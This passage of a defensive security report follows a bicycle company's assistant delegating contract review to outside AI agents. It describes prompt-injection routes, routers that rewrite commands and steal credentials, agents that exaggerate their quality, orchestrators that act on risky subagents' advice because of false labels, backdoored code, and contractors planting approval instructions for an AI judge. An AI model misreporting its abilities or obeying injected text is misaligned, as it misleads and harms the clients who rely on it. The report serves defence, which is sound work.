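Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some attacks will fool the model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around the model must prevent that text from triggering harmful actions. This protection doesn't depend on the model spotting the attack.

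One defense is to have the client agent commit to a plan before it reads anything from outside. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, and the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending an email to that one address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or another recipient, but it can change the email's contents. For the contract review, the plan might be to send the draft, save the reply and tell the owner that it has arrived, so no reply could make the assistant buy shares or run a program.

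*PlanGuard* (2026) checks an agent's actions against a plan made in isolation, but acknowledges that the plan doesn't protect details that have to come from untrusted text. If the user says "pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected, but it can't determine the right amount or recipient.

A stricter design uses two models. A privileged model chooses the actions and never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. In some versions, the quarantined model can return only values in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. In others, ordinary software stores its answer under a label, and the privileged model uses the label to choose where the text goes without reading it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the two-model design to an assistant that arranges meetings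 by email. The quarantined agent reads the other person's messages, and the privileged agent chooses between replying with new times and ending the exchange.

For a contract with 24 clauses, the bicycle company could divide the reply like this:

| Part of the reply | Who handles it | What a hostile contractor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for each clause: low, medium or high risk | The privileged model | Rate a dangerous clause as low risk |
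| Suggested wording | Software stores it unread and shows it to the owner as plain text | Suggest bad wording, or try to persuade the owner |
| A question for the client, chosen from a fixed list | The privileged model | Ask a permitted question without needing the answer |
| Anything else | Software rejects it | Nothing, apart from delaying the job |

The 24 ratings, each with three possible values, can carry at most 24 × log₂(3), or about 38 bits. That is roughly the information in five typed characters, too little for a sentence that redirects the assistant. The suggested wording has no such limit, so it could redirect the assistant if the owner pasted it back into the chat and asked the assistant to act on it. A separate model without tools could explain the wording to the owner instead. The software should also remove links, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a link in an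 agent's output can itself leak data.

The same separation would help with the other attacks. The client could choose contractors by fixed skill codes and prices, without letting its privileged model read their descriptions. It could also keep the rules for assigning jobs in ordinary software, where no message can change them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that systems need explicit mechanisms of this kind, but they did not test one.

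*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a related rule. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse, an injection can't do more harm than the paper's definition of security allows. The proof covers attacks that follow a schedule set in advance, but not tools whose replies depend on what the client sends them, and a contractor's replies nearly always do.

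### The cost on open-ended work

Fixed plans work badly when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that even an innocent error, such as a missing software component, can stop an agent that isn't allowed to change its plan. They argue that general-purpose agents need to replan, but replanning lets outside text influence the agent's decisions again.

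Tests can hide this drawback. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular test of prompt injection, require a change of plan or permissions. They also criticise existing tests for using fixed attacks that don't adapt to the defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on more changeable tasks. GPT-4o completed about 50% of these tasks without a defence and far fewer with one. The best-performing defence, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on the new test. It relies on a model trained to resist injection, so the drop isn't unique to defences that use fixed plans.

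An agent can recover some flexibility by planning for several possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a system in which a planner writes the whole procedure, including loops and branches, before a quarantined model looks at the screen. The bicycle company's assistant could prepare an answer in case the reviewer asks which country's law applies, and refer any unexpected question to the owner. This works only for situations the planner can foresee.

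Checking each reply just before the client uses it is less restrictive than a fixed plan. Liu and colleagues built a guard that can accept a reply as information without letting it authorise an action. On 195 pairs of finance tasks, it cut the share of attacks that got through from 86% to 54%, and the share of those that changed the outcome from 66% to 31%. Task completion fell from 99.8% to 95.1% on average, but to 77% for one type of task. A fixed plan would stop far more attacks in tasks that allow one.

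When an agent has to replan, Xiang and colleagues would have a model judge the proposed change from a short structured description, without seeing the contractor's text, and leave ambiguous cases to a person. Unit 42 recommends that the person confirm sensitive actions outside the chat, for example through a phone notification, so that the contractor can't influence the wording of the question. The owner of the bicycle company would seldom need to confirm actions during a contract review, which follows nearly the same steps every time. If the assistant were negotiating with the supplier's agent, almost every reply could call for a new decision, and the owner would have to approve many of these decisions or accept more risk.

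## Whether the contractor is what it claims to be

The bicycle company's assistant decides how much to tell the legal-review agent based partly on who appears to run it. But the firm named on the agent card may use a different model from the one it advertises, or pass the draft to companies not listed on the card.

### The operator, the model and everyone in between

| Question | What could go wrong in the contract review | Possible evidence |
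|---|---|---|
| Who operates the contractor? | A stranger imitates a law firm's agent and collects contracts | A digital signature |
| Which model does the work? | The operator advertises a strong model and runs a cheaper one | A comparison with the real model's answers, or sealed hardware |
| Who handles the data in between? | A reseller the company has never heard of reads the draft | Planted fake secrets, or sealed hardware |

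A signed agent card can identify the operator. The operator signs the card with a private key, and the assistant checks the signature with the matching public key. The assistant has to get that public key from a trustworthy source, such as the firm's own website.

The signature would stay valid if the operator switched to a cheaper model the next day or started forwarding contracts to another firm.

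### Agents that exaggerate

Suppose five legal agents each publish a quality score between 0 and 1, and one of them lies:

| Agent | True quality | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The company would get an average quality of 0.70 by picking an agent at random, but only 0.50 by picking agent E, which has the highest published score. A client that relies on self-reported quality can therefore do worse than one that ignores it, which *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) calls the provenance paradox.

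Prakash simulated ten agents with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them exaggerated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their published scores above those of all the honest agents. Over 100 tasks for each method, choosing by published score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95, but the simulation looked up the true values, so this is the result perfect checking would achieve.

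Choosing an agent by self-reported score can be worse than choosing at random, depending on the liar's true quality. If agent E's true quality were 0.80, choosing it would beat the random average, which would then be 0.76. Prakash varied the share of liars, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents, and choosing by self-reported score did worse than chance in 10 of 36 combinations. Most of these had at least 30% liars and medium or large exaggerations.

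A test with real models was too small to add much. The weakest of three Claude set-ups, which was told to answer in one or two sentences, claimed the highest score. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing by claimed score led to an average mark of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for choosing at random. Always choosing the strongest model, which also graded the answers, led to 9.30 as well.

Prakash proposes labeling each score with its source: the agent itself, the client's own record of earlier jobs, a named third party, or a standard test. The assistant could then ignore scores that agents gave themselves. But the third parties that would check agents and sign the results don't exist yet in this design, and their scores would go out of date whenever an operator changed the model behind its agent.

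### Trusting a familiar name

A client may give more weight to a contractor's name than to good evidence about its work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator had four subagents, one with a secret harmful or reckless goal and three that served the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to choose which subagent to trust with the work.

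The researchers also varied the labels on the subagents. Some labels were accurate, some swapped two models' names, and some misstated whether a subagent came from the orchestrator's own model family. In one task, the user wanted to free up disk space with a cleaning program that would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to an outside model falsely labelled as a member of its own family, which ran the program. The subagent that really was from that family only inspected the program. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

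The paper covers 27,826 valid runs of 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three kinds of agent software. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases across the systems, with rates from 48.0% to 100%. Such contradictions were uncommon, though, and the risky subagent kept its authority after one in 760 runs, less than 3% of the total.

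The orchestrators often had better advice available. In the eight systems that used the OpenCode software, when the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, another gave a safer answer in 84.0% of tasks, but the safer answer decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it arrived afterwards.

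With false family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9% with true labels. The share of tasks in which that response determined the outcome rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the set of models changed along with the label in the paper's examples.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Their scores for the harm left at the end of a run, where higher is worse, were:

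| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving results in 20 of 24 comparisons across the eight things the researchers measured. But it slightly increased final harm under two of the three kinds of software. Proving the labels genuine increased final harm under all three. The researchers attribute this to proof making a label more credible, even though a genuine label is no evidence that a particular answer is safe.

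The bicycle company could use ordinary software to check each contractor's signature and decide who may receive the draft and the payment. The software could then remove the contractors' names from two reviews of the same clause before the assistant's model compares them.

### What a router can see and change

Many agents reach their models through a router (sometimes called a gateway or relay), a service that offers models from many companies at one address and on one bill. The assistant might use one for its own model, and the legal-review agent might use one without telling its clients.

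Despite encryption, the router can read every prompt, document, password and reply, and it can change any of them before passing them on. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the client's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the model's provider.

Suppose the assistant's model replies "save the review in the contracts folder". A malicious router could change this to "email the contracts folder to this address", and the assistant would have no original to compare it with. This would bypass the two-model defence against hostile replies, because the attacker would be writing commands that appear to come from the privileged model. A list of approved addresses would still block the email.

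In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that do such things. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, an article about the study, the researchers opened an account on each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and carried out every command that came back.

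| What the router did | Routers, out of 428 |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used a fake Amazon cloud key planted in the traffic | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 1 |

About 2% of the routers tampered with commands, and about 4% abused credentials. Of the nine that inserted code, two tried to avoid detection. One did so only after handling 50 requests, and the other only when an agent was running without human approval on Rust or Go projects. Other routers may have had triggers that the test never set off, so the true number could be higher. But the sample came from free lists and small online shops, so the rates may not apply to large commercial routers.

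A client is unlikely to notice when a router carefully changes a model's response. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 400 prepared attacks against four widely used coding agents in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* In the subtler attacks, the router also rewrote the model's explanation to match the malicious command. None of the agents resisted without extra defences. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each response helped only partly.

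An attacker can also take over an honest operator's router. LiteLLM is a popular open-source router that companies install themselves. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 294 of 3,074 installations accepted the example administrator key, which exposed the keys their owners used to pay for models. Fu and colleagues add that in March 2026 attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

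### Hidden subcontractors

When a client hires one firm, several others may also handle the client's data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos investigated this by planting fake secrets. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working login keys for empty Amazon accounts, so if someone used a key, the company could tell which prompt they had read.

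*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and within hours they were testing some of the keys in those requests.

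*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the reseller with the lowest price. Any reseller who turned on logging could read and keep the prompts without having to break in, and the resellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. A customer who sent confidential documents through this marketplace would have been sharing them with strangers.

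Many of the prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting, which asks the service not to store them, but the attackers still obtained some of these. One Chinese AI lab's systems also opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked as private. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. It said it had found no sign that prompts had reached third parties.

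MiniMax's explanation shows why a planted link is weaker evidence of misuse than a planted key. An automatic scanner can open a link without anyone intending misuse, but someone who tries to log in with a key from another person's prompt has clearly misused it. The prompt may have leaked even if nobody uses the key, because a thief might want only the contract.

OpenRouter, a large router, reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it offers, some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. It also began examining network connections to find providers that forward requests to third parties. A small client has little hope of finding out by itself where its requests go if a company whose business is connecting customers to these providers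 has to investigate.

The bicycle company could put a different unused email address in each contractor's copy of the draft. Mail to one of those addresses would show which copy had leaked, but not which company in the chain leaked it. The bicycle company could also forbid subcontracting in the terms of the job. Prakash's design includes a field for the maximum number of further handovers, but the software records the limit without enforcing it.

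### Testing for a substituted model

A client can check whether an operator runs the model it advertises by sending the same questions to the service and to the genuine model and comparing the answers. The null hypothesis, which the client tries to disprove, is that the service's answers come from the advertised model. The client then calculates how unusual those answers would be if it were true.

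The test is more sensitive if it uses questions that the genuine model usually gets right and cheaper models often get wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the genuine model answers 95% of them correctly and the substitute 55%. If the operator replaces a share r of the answers, the expected score is:

expected score = (1 − r) × 95% + r × 55%

The client asks 100 questions and raises an alarm if ten or more answers are wrong:

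| Share of answers replaced | Expected correct answers | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 3% |
| 5% | 93 | 16% |
| 10% | 91 | 41% |
| 25% | 85 | 94% |
| All | 55 | Almost 100% |

The 3% in the top row is the false alarm rate. A client can easily catch an operator that replaces every answer, but would usually miss one that replaces one in ten. Halving the share of replaced answers halves the gap in scores, so the client needs roughly four times as many questions to detect it. Even asking more questions fails if the operator recognises the test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

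Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, describe several such tests, including one of their own:

| Test | What it compares | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | The rank of the service's answers among the genuine model's | A copy of the genuine model to run |
| Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint (KBF) | Which obscure facts a model reliably gets right and which it reliably gets wrong | The genuine model's pattern of answers |
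| Wu and colleagues' test | The share of selected questions answered correctly | Access to the official service at about the same time |

In a rank-based test, the client might collect 99 answers to a question from the genuine model and one from the service, then rank all 100 by how likely the genuine model is to produce them. If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its ranks over many questions should be spread evenly. Answers from a different model tend to cluster in part of the ranking.

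The rank-based test can use any question, so it is harder for an operator to recognise. But the tester has to run the genuine model, so the test works only for models whose developers publish them. KBF and Wu and colleagues' test also work for models available only as a paid service, but they depend on specially chosen questions. An operator might also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's pattern of answers, and Wu and colleagues cite a system, GhostPrint, that does this.

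These tests suit a service that only passes on a model's answers. The legal-review agent adds its own instructions, tools and documents, which change its answers, and there is no official copy of the agent to compare it with. The assistant could ask it obscure factual questions, but the agent might look up the answers or refuse to discuss anything except contracts. Any difference between its answers and the advertised model's would therefore be weak evidence that the model had been substituted.

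### What 20 relays delivered

Wu and colleagues applied their test to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. Seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others returned answers that differed from the official model's for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and altered answers is plausible but not firmly established.

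The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Seven of the 35 went from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Six relays failed in both rounds. A relay that passes once may therefore fail two weeks later, either because the operator changed something or because the test is imprecise.

A relay could fail even if its operator did not swap the model. It might have added instructions, altered settings or reused stored answers, and its terms might allow this. The relays were chosen partly for convenience, and each had to have an English website and accept cards or PayPal, so the results are not an estimate for the whole market.

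In their billing records, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. Six relays let customers see their balances, and all six charged exactly their listed price per token. But one of them also charged for the unexplained tokens, which a client that checked only the price per token would have missed.

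Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses, whereas Liu's group had caught nine routers inserting it. The results are compatible because Wu's group sent separate, harmless requests to relays that took ordinary payment, with no agent carrying out commands and no credentials to steal. Four relays returned requests to use tools after the researchers had explicitly disabled tools, though none did so in the second round. An assistant should therefore enforce such limits in its own software, even if it has told the service about them.

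### How sealed hardware proves which program runs

All these tests are ways to infer what a service does from its answers. Attestation gives more direct evidence through a signed statement, usually from hardware, that identifies the program running on a machine. It relies on an enclave, a part of the machine that isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or change the program's data while it runs.

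In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented a router called AEGIS that works this way. Before sending anything, a client goes through these steps:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code, the exact instructions for building it, and a hash of the finished program. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The operator signs these and enters them in a public log.
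2. The client inspects the source code, builds the program itself and confirms that it gets the same hash.
3. The client connects to the router and sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware calculates the hash of the program in the enclave. It signs a statement containing that hash, the client's random number and a fingerprint of the enclave's encryption certificate.
5. The client checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that all three items are correct.
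6. Only then does the client send its request, encrypted so that the enclave alone can read it.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The certificate's fingerprint prevents the operator from presenting a genuine statement from an enclave while directing the client's connection to a different program. If any check fails, the client sends nothing. Xie and colleagues contrast this with earlier sealed routers that clients could verify only after sending their data.

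AEGIS keeps most of a router outside the enclave, including logins, billing and the choice of account at the model provider. The part inside has 851 lines of code and forwards requests and replies without changing them. It can send requests only to addresses written into the program, so the operator can't redirect a prompt to an unapproved reseller without changing the program's hash. AEGIS is therefore a technical barrier to hidden subcontracting as well as tampering, at least for the next company in the chain.

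The researchers tried all four types of attack from Liu's study: rewriting commands, substituting a lookalike software package, attacking only under chosen conditions, and stealing secrets. Every type worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. Forwarding through the enclave added about six milliseconds per request. The researchers also ran a small trial to see whether a client could have its own coding agent inspect the program. They planted ten security flaws, of which one agent found all ten and another found eight.

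### What the hardware leaves open

The operator still sees the length and timing of messages, which might reveal that a client is sending a long contract. Xie and colleagues also assume that nobody extracts data by physically attacking the hardware or observing side effects of its operation. The model provider still receives the readable text. AEGIS would not have prevented the prompt leaks that Dragos found at hosting companies, because those breaches happened at the receiving end of the connection.

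The paper also states a more basic limit: "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". If the published program copied every contract to its operator, the hardware would still correctly confirm that this program was running. The client is protected only if somebody has read and understood the code. This is feasible for 851 lines that forward text. But an agent that reviews contracts also includes a language model, and nobody can predict the model's advice by reading its billions of parameters.

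The legal-review agent's operator could still make good use of an enclave. If the enclave held the whole agent, including the model, the hash would change whenever the operator altered either. The company could then test the agent once and, if the hash still matched, know that the same program was handling its next contract. If the agent sent the draft to a model outside the enclave, that model's operator could read the draft and could replace the model without changing the hash. In either case, an agent that had always overlooked liability caps would pass every hash check.

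## Checking the work that comes back

The bicycle company can use a matching hash to confirm which program reviewed its contract, but it still has to decide whether to believe the review. It hired the legal-review agent because it couldn't do the work itself, so it needs checks that are easier than doing the review.

### Error, saved effort and manipulation

A manipulated result is wrong, biased or incomplete in a way that benefits the contractor or whoever pays or controls it. An honest error favours nobody in particular. A contractor that saves effort gains from doing less work but has no stake in what the answer is. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a lazy provider that stops training a model early and a malicious one that plants a hidden fault in it.

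| What happened | What the company receives | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A review that misreads the liability cap | Nobody |
| Saved effort | A review by a cheap model that skimmed the last ten pages | The operator, whatever the review says |
| Manipulation: wrong | A statement that the €20,000 cap is normal for a deal of this size | The supplier, which has paid the operator |
| Manipulation: biased | Two pages on trivial risks and half a line on the cap | The supplier |
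| Manipulation: incomplete | A review in which every sentence is true but the cap never appears | The supplier |

A series of faulty contract reviews can help a company tell manipulation from honest mistakes. Suppose the company finds ten mistakes over several years and all ten favour its suppliers. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of this would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The company would have good reason to suspect manipulation, although a model trained mostly on contracts written by suppliers might produce the same pattern without any manipulation.

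### What a check costs

| Work | How the client can check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Run a program that checks every step | The theorem may not be the one the client needed |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | The code may fail on inputs the tests don't cover |
| A contract review | Look up each clause it cites, then have a lawyer reread the contract | The lawyer may misjudge a risk or miss one |
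| Open-ended research | Repeat much of the work | Other sources or methods might change the conclusion |

How much work it takes to check a contract review depends on the type of mistake. The assistant can easily confirm that a clause exists and that the review describes it correctly. Checking for omissions requires somebody to read the whole contract, which is most of the job the company was paying for. Leaving something out is therefore the manipulation that takes a contractor the least effort and is hardest for the client to detect.

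Long jobs are also harder to check than short ones. According to the 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, current verification methods can handle runs of 5 to 30 actions in limited settings such as customer service, but not runs of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings such as software engineering.

If the legal-review agent subcontracts the translation, Tomašev and colleagues would have it check the translator's work and pass a signed report of that check to the assistant. The assistant then relies on the legal-review agent's ability to judge Chinese legal translation, which the assistant cannot easily test.

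### Why passing tests can miss a hidden fault

Suppose the company hires a contractor to write a small program that works out the monthly battery price from the formula in the contract. The program is correct except when the order number ends in six particular digits, when it adds 5% to the price. One order number in a million has that ending, so 1,000 random tests would find the fault with a probability of:

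1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Tomašev and colleagues call this a backdoor. The work stays useful, so the client has no reason to look for a fault, but somebody who knows the trigger can exploit it later. If the contractor knows which tests the client will run, it can choose a trigger that none of them covers. The company would do better to have somebody read the program, if it is short, or to add its own rule that holds any invoice more than 2% above last month's price until the owner sees it.

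The tests may also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that agents write to check other agents' work. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a checker with a list of permitted actions but left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had tried out its checker but never confirmed that it would accept a complete correct solution. Existing tests have similar problems. The researchers dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of confirmed defects in the source material. A client that withholds payment whenever a checker reports a failure would therefore sometimes leave an honest contractor unpaid for correct work.

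When no program can judge the work, a client can use a language model to check it. But the model has to read the contractor's answer, so the contractor can include instructions in the answer to approve it. Tomašev and colleagues list this attack among the ways a malicious contractor can defeat verification.

### Spot checks

Checking every job thoroughly may cost more than using the contractor saves. A client that sends out many jobs can check a random sample of them instead.

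Let *a* be the share of jobs the client checks and *k* the number of jobs the contractor corrupts. Each corrupted job escapes checking with probability 1 − *a*. If the client picks jobs independently, all *k* escape with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ, so:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

With 5% of jobs checked, the results are:

| Corrupted jobs | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
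| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

Spot checks work well against a contractor that cheats routinely, such as one that runs a cheap model on every invoice, but badly against one that behaves well for a year and then corrupts one important contract. The client has to check 95% of all jobs to have a 95% chance of catching a single corrupted job. Even when the cheating is routine, a client that checks 5% of jobs will let through an average of 19 corrupted jobs before it checks one.

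The formula assumes that a check always finds the corruption. If checks find it only half the time, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching a contractor who corrupts 60 jobs falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the contractor can't tell which jobs the client will check, so the client should choose them after the work has come back and avoid habits such as checking only the first job of the month.

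A random sample is as likely to include a €50 purchase order as a €150,000 supply contract. The bicycle company could instead have a lawyer read every contract above a certain value and a random sample of the rest. Whether a small chance of detection deters the contractor depends on what it would lose if the client caught it.

### Hiring three contractors

The assistant could also put the same question to several contractors and take the majority answer. Suppose the question is whether late-delivery penalties count towards the liability cap, and each of three contractors independently answers correctly 90% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

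0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Most of this gain comes from the assumption that the contractors make their mistakes independently.

| The three contractors | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 97.2% |
| Use related models, and in half of all jobs give identical answers | 93.6% |
| Always give identical answers because they run the same model | 90% |
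| One is malicious and always wrong | 81% |
| One owner runs two of them and wants the wrong answer | 0% |

If one of the three contractors is malicious, the majority vote is right only when both of the others are, which happens 81% of the time (0.9²). The company would do better to hire one honest contractor, who is right 90% of the time.

Agents with different names and owners may still run the same model, and the assistant usually can't tell. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models could make many agents fail together. They also describe schemes that reward checkers who agree with the majority. This encourages each checker to predict what the others will say, which is usually the truth if the truth is easy to find. But checkers that share a model may all make the same mistake and be rewarded for agreeing.

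Redundancy also increases the privacy risk, because each of the three contractors receives the whole draft. If each operator has a 2% chance of misusing the draft, the chance that at least one of the three misuses it is about 6%. As a compromise, the assistant could ask one contractor for the full review and send the others only the two or three clauses where a mistake would be expensive, with names removed.

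### Combining written answers

Real reviews are pages of text, so the assistant can't just count votes. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tests several ways of combining written answers when some of the agents are malicious.

The researchers built a system for each of five fields: education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each system, a manager agent handed subtasks to four groups of ten agents, and the attacker controlled two agents in one of the groups. The honest agents ran on a mix of six models. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the 500 tasks they used, and Claude Opus 5 checked the answers.

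The attacker built a copy of the manager, tested several false answers on it, had another model explain why each succeeded or failed, and revised them for up to 15 rounds. When the attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the manager's model and its method of combining answers, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against existing methods. When the attacker knew none of these and the manager summarised all ten answers, it spoiled the final answer in 61% of the news tasks and got its own answer accepted in 49%.

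The manager's model reads all ten answers together and summarizes them rather than counting votes. Two malicious agents out of ten would lose a vote, but in a summary, one persuasive false answer can outweigh eight plain correct ones. Methods that picked the answer with the highest confidence score also failed, since a malicious agent can write very confidently.

Wang and colleagues' own method, SecMAS, selects the answer that most resembles the others. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar each pair is. With *m* agents, of which at most *f* are malicious:

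score of an answer = sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it

With ten agents, two of them malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six closest neighbours. In an invented example, honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.6 to the malicious ones, and the two malicious answers are identical. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious answer scores 1.0 for its match with the other malicious answer plus 5 × 0.6 for five honest ones, a total of 4.0, so the software selects an honest answer.

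Attacks on SecMAS succeeded in at most 2% of tasks, including attacks designed specifically against it. When nobody attacked, its answers were about as good as those from the other methods. SecMAS also resisted attacks when three in ten agents were malicious, but it became vulnerable when the researchers configured it for one attacker and there were two. They recommend assuming that nearly half the agents are malicious, which hardly affected answer quality in their tests. Their mathematical guarantee requires *m* to be greater than 2*f* + 1, so a client needs at least four contractors to tolerate one malicious contractor.

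In the experiment, attacks succeeded less often as the researchers increased the number of different models in the pool from two to eight. This may be partly because the attacker found it harder to predict the responses of a more varied group.

SecMAS assumes that most agents are honest and competent. If seven out of ten honest reviewers overlook the liability cap, the method will probably select one of those seven reviews and discard the three that noticed it. Similarity of meaning is also a coarse measure. In the targeted attacks, the false answers differed substantially from the true ones. A review that matched the honest ones except for one sentence calling the cap "reasonable" would be harder to distinguish from them, and that sentence might be all the supplier wanted. A good method of combining answers also helps only if the client follows the answer it produces, and the orchestrators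 in the TrustFork tests often failed to follow a safer answer when they received one.

### Refereed delegation

When two contractors disagree and the client can't tell which is right, a majority vote can't settle the dispute. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a client with little computing power can settle it for ordinary computer programs. The method, called refereed delegation, gives the client the correct answer as long as at least one contractor is honest.

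Suppose two contractors run the same million-step program from the same state and return different results. There must be a step that both started in the same state but finished in different states. A referee, who can be the client, finds that step by repeatedly halving the computation. In each round, both contractors send a hash of the machine's state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half next, and otherwise the first.

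Here is how this would go if the contractors first diverged at step 640,000:

| Round | Step compared | Do the hashes match? | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | No | 625,000 to 687,500 |
| 20 | | | One step |

Twenty halvings are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The referee then carries out the one remaining step, which doesn't require a copy of the whole machine, and sees which contractor's result was wrong. In the version in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a contractor supplies the few memory values that the step reads or writes, and the referee checks them against the hash both sides had agreed on.

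A dishonest agent can't avoid detection by inventing consistent hashes. The computation it reports starts from the true state and ends with a false result, so at least one step must be false. Checking a computation a thousand times longer would take only about ten more rounds.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method to machine learning. Their referee first finds the training step where two providers diverged, then the single mathematical operation within that step. Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. If every provider is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong answer.

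### Why language-model work strains the method

Refereed delegation requires each step to give the same result every time, but computers running the same model often get different results. They round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a machine rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. Different graphics chips add in different orders, so two honest providers can get slightly different numbers and eventually different words.

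Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip do its calculations in the same order. It made a small Llama model about 60% slower. They estimate that the total cost, including this slowdown and the hiring of at least two providers, is less than ten times the cost of running the program once.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a marketplace of agents, acknowledges that an auditor who reruns a job and gets different text hasn't proved anything, so it relies on economic penalties and reputation instead. Two providers can avoid this problem by using the same random seed, but only if both run the same model on the same input.

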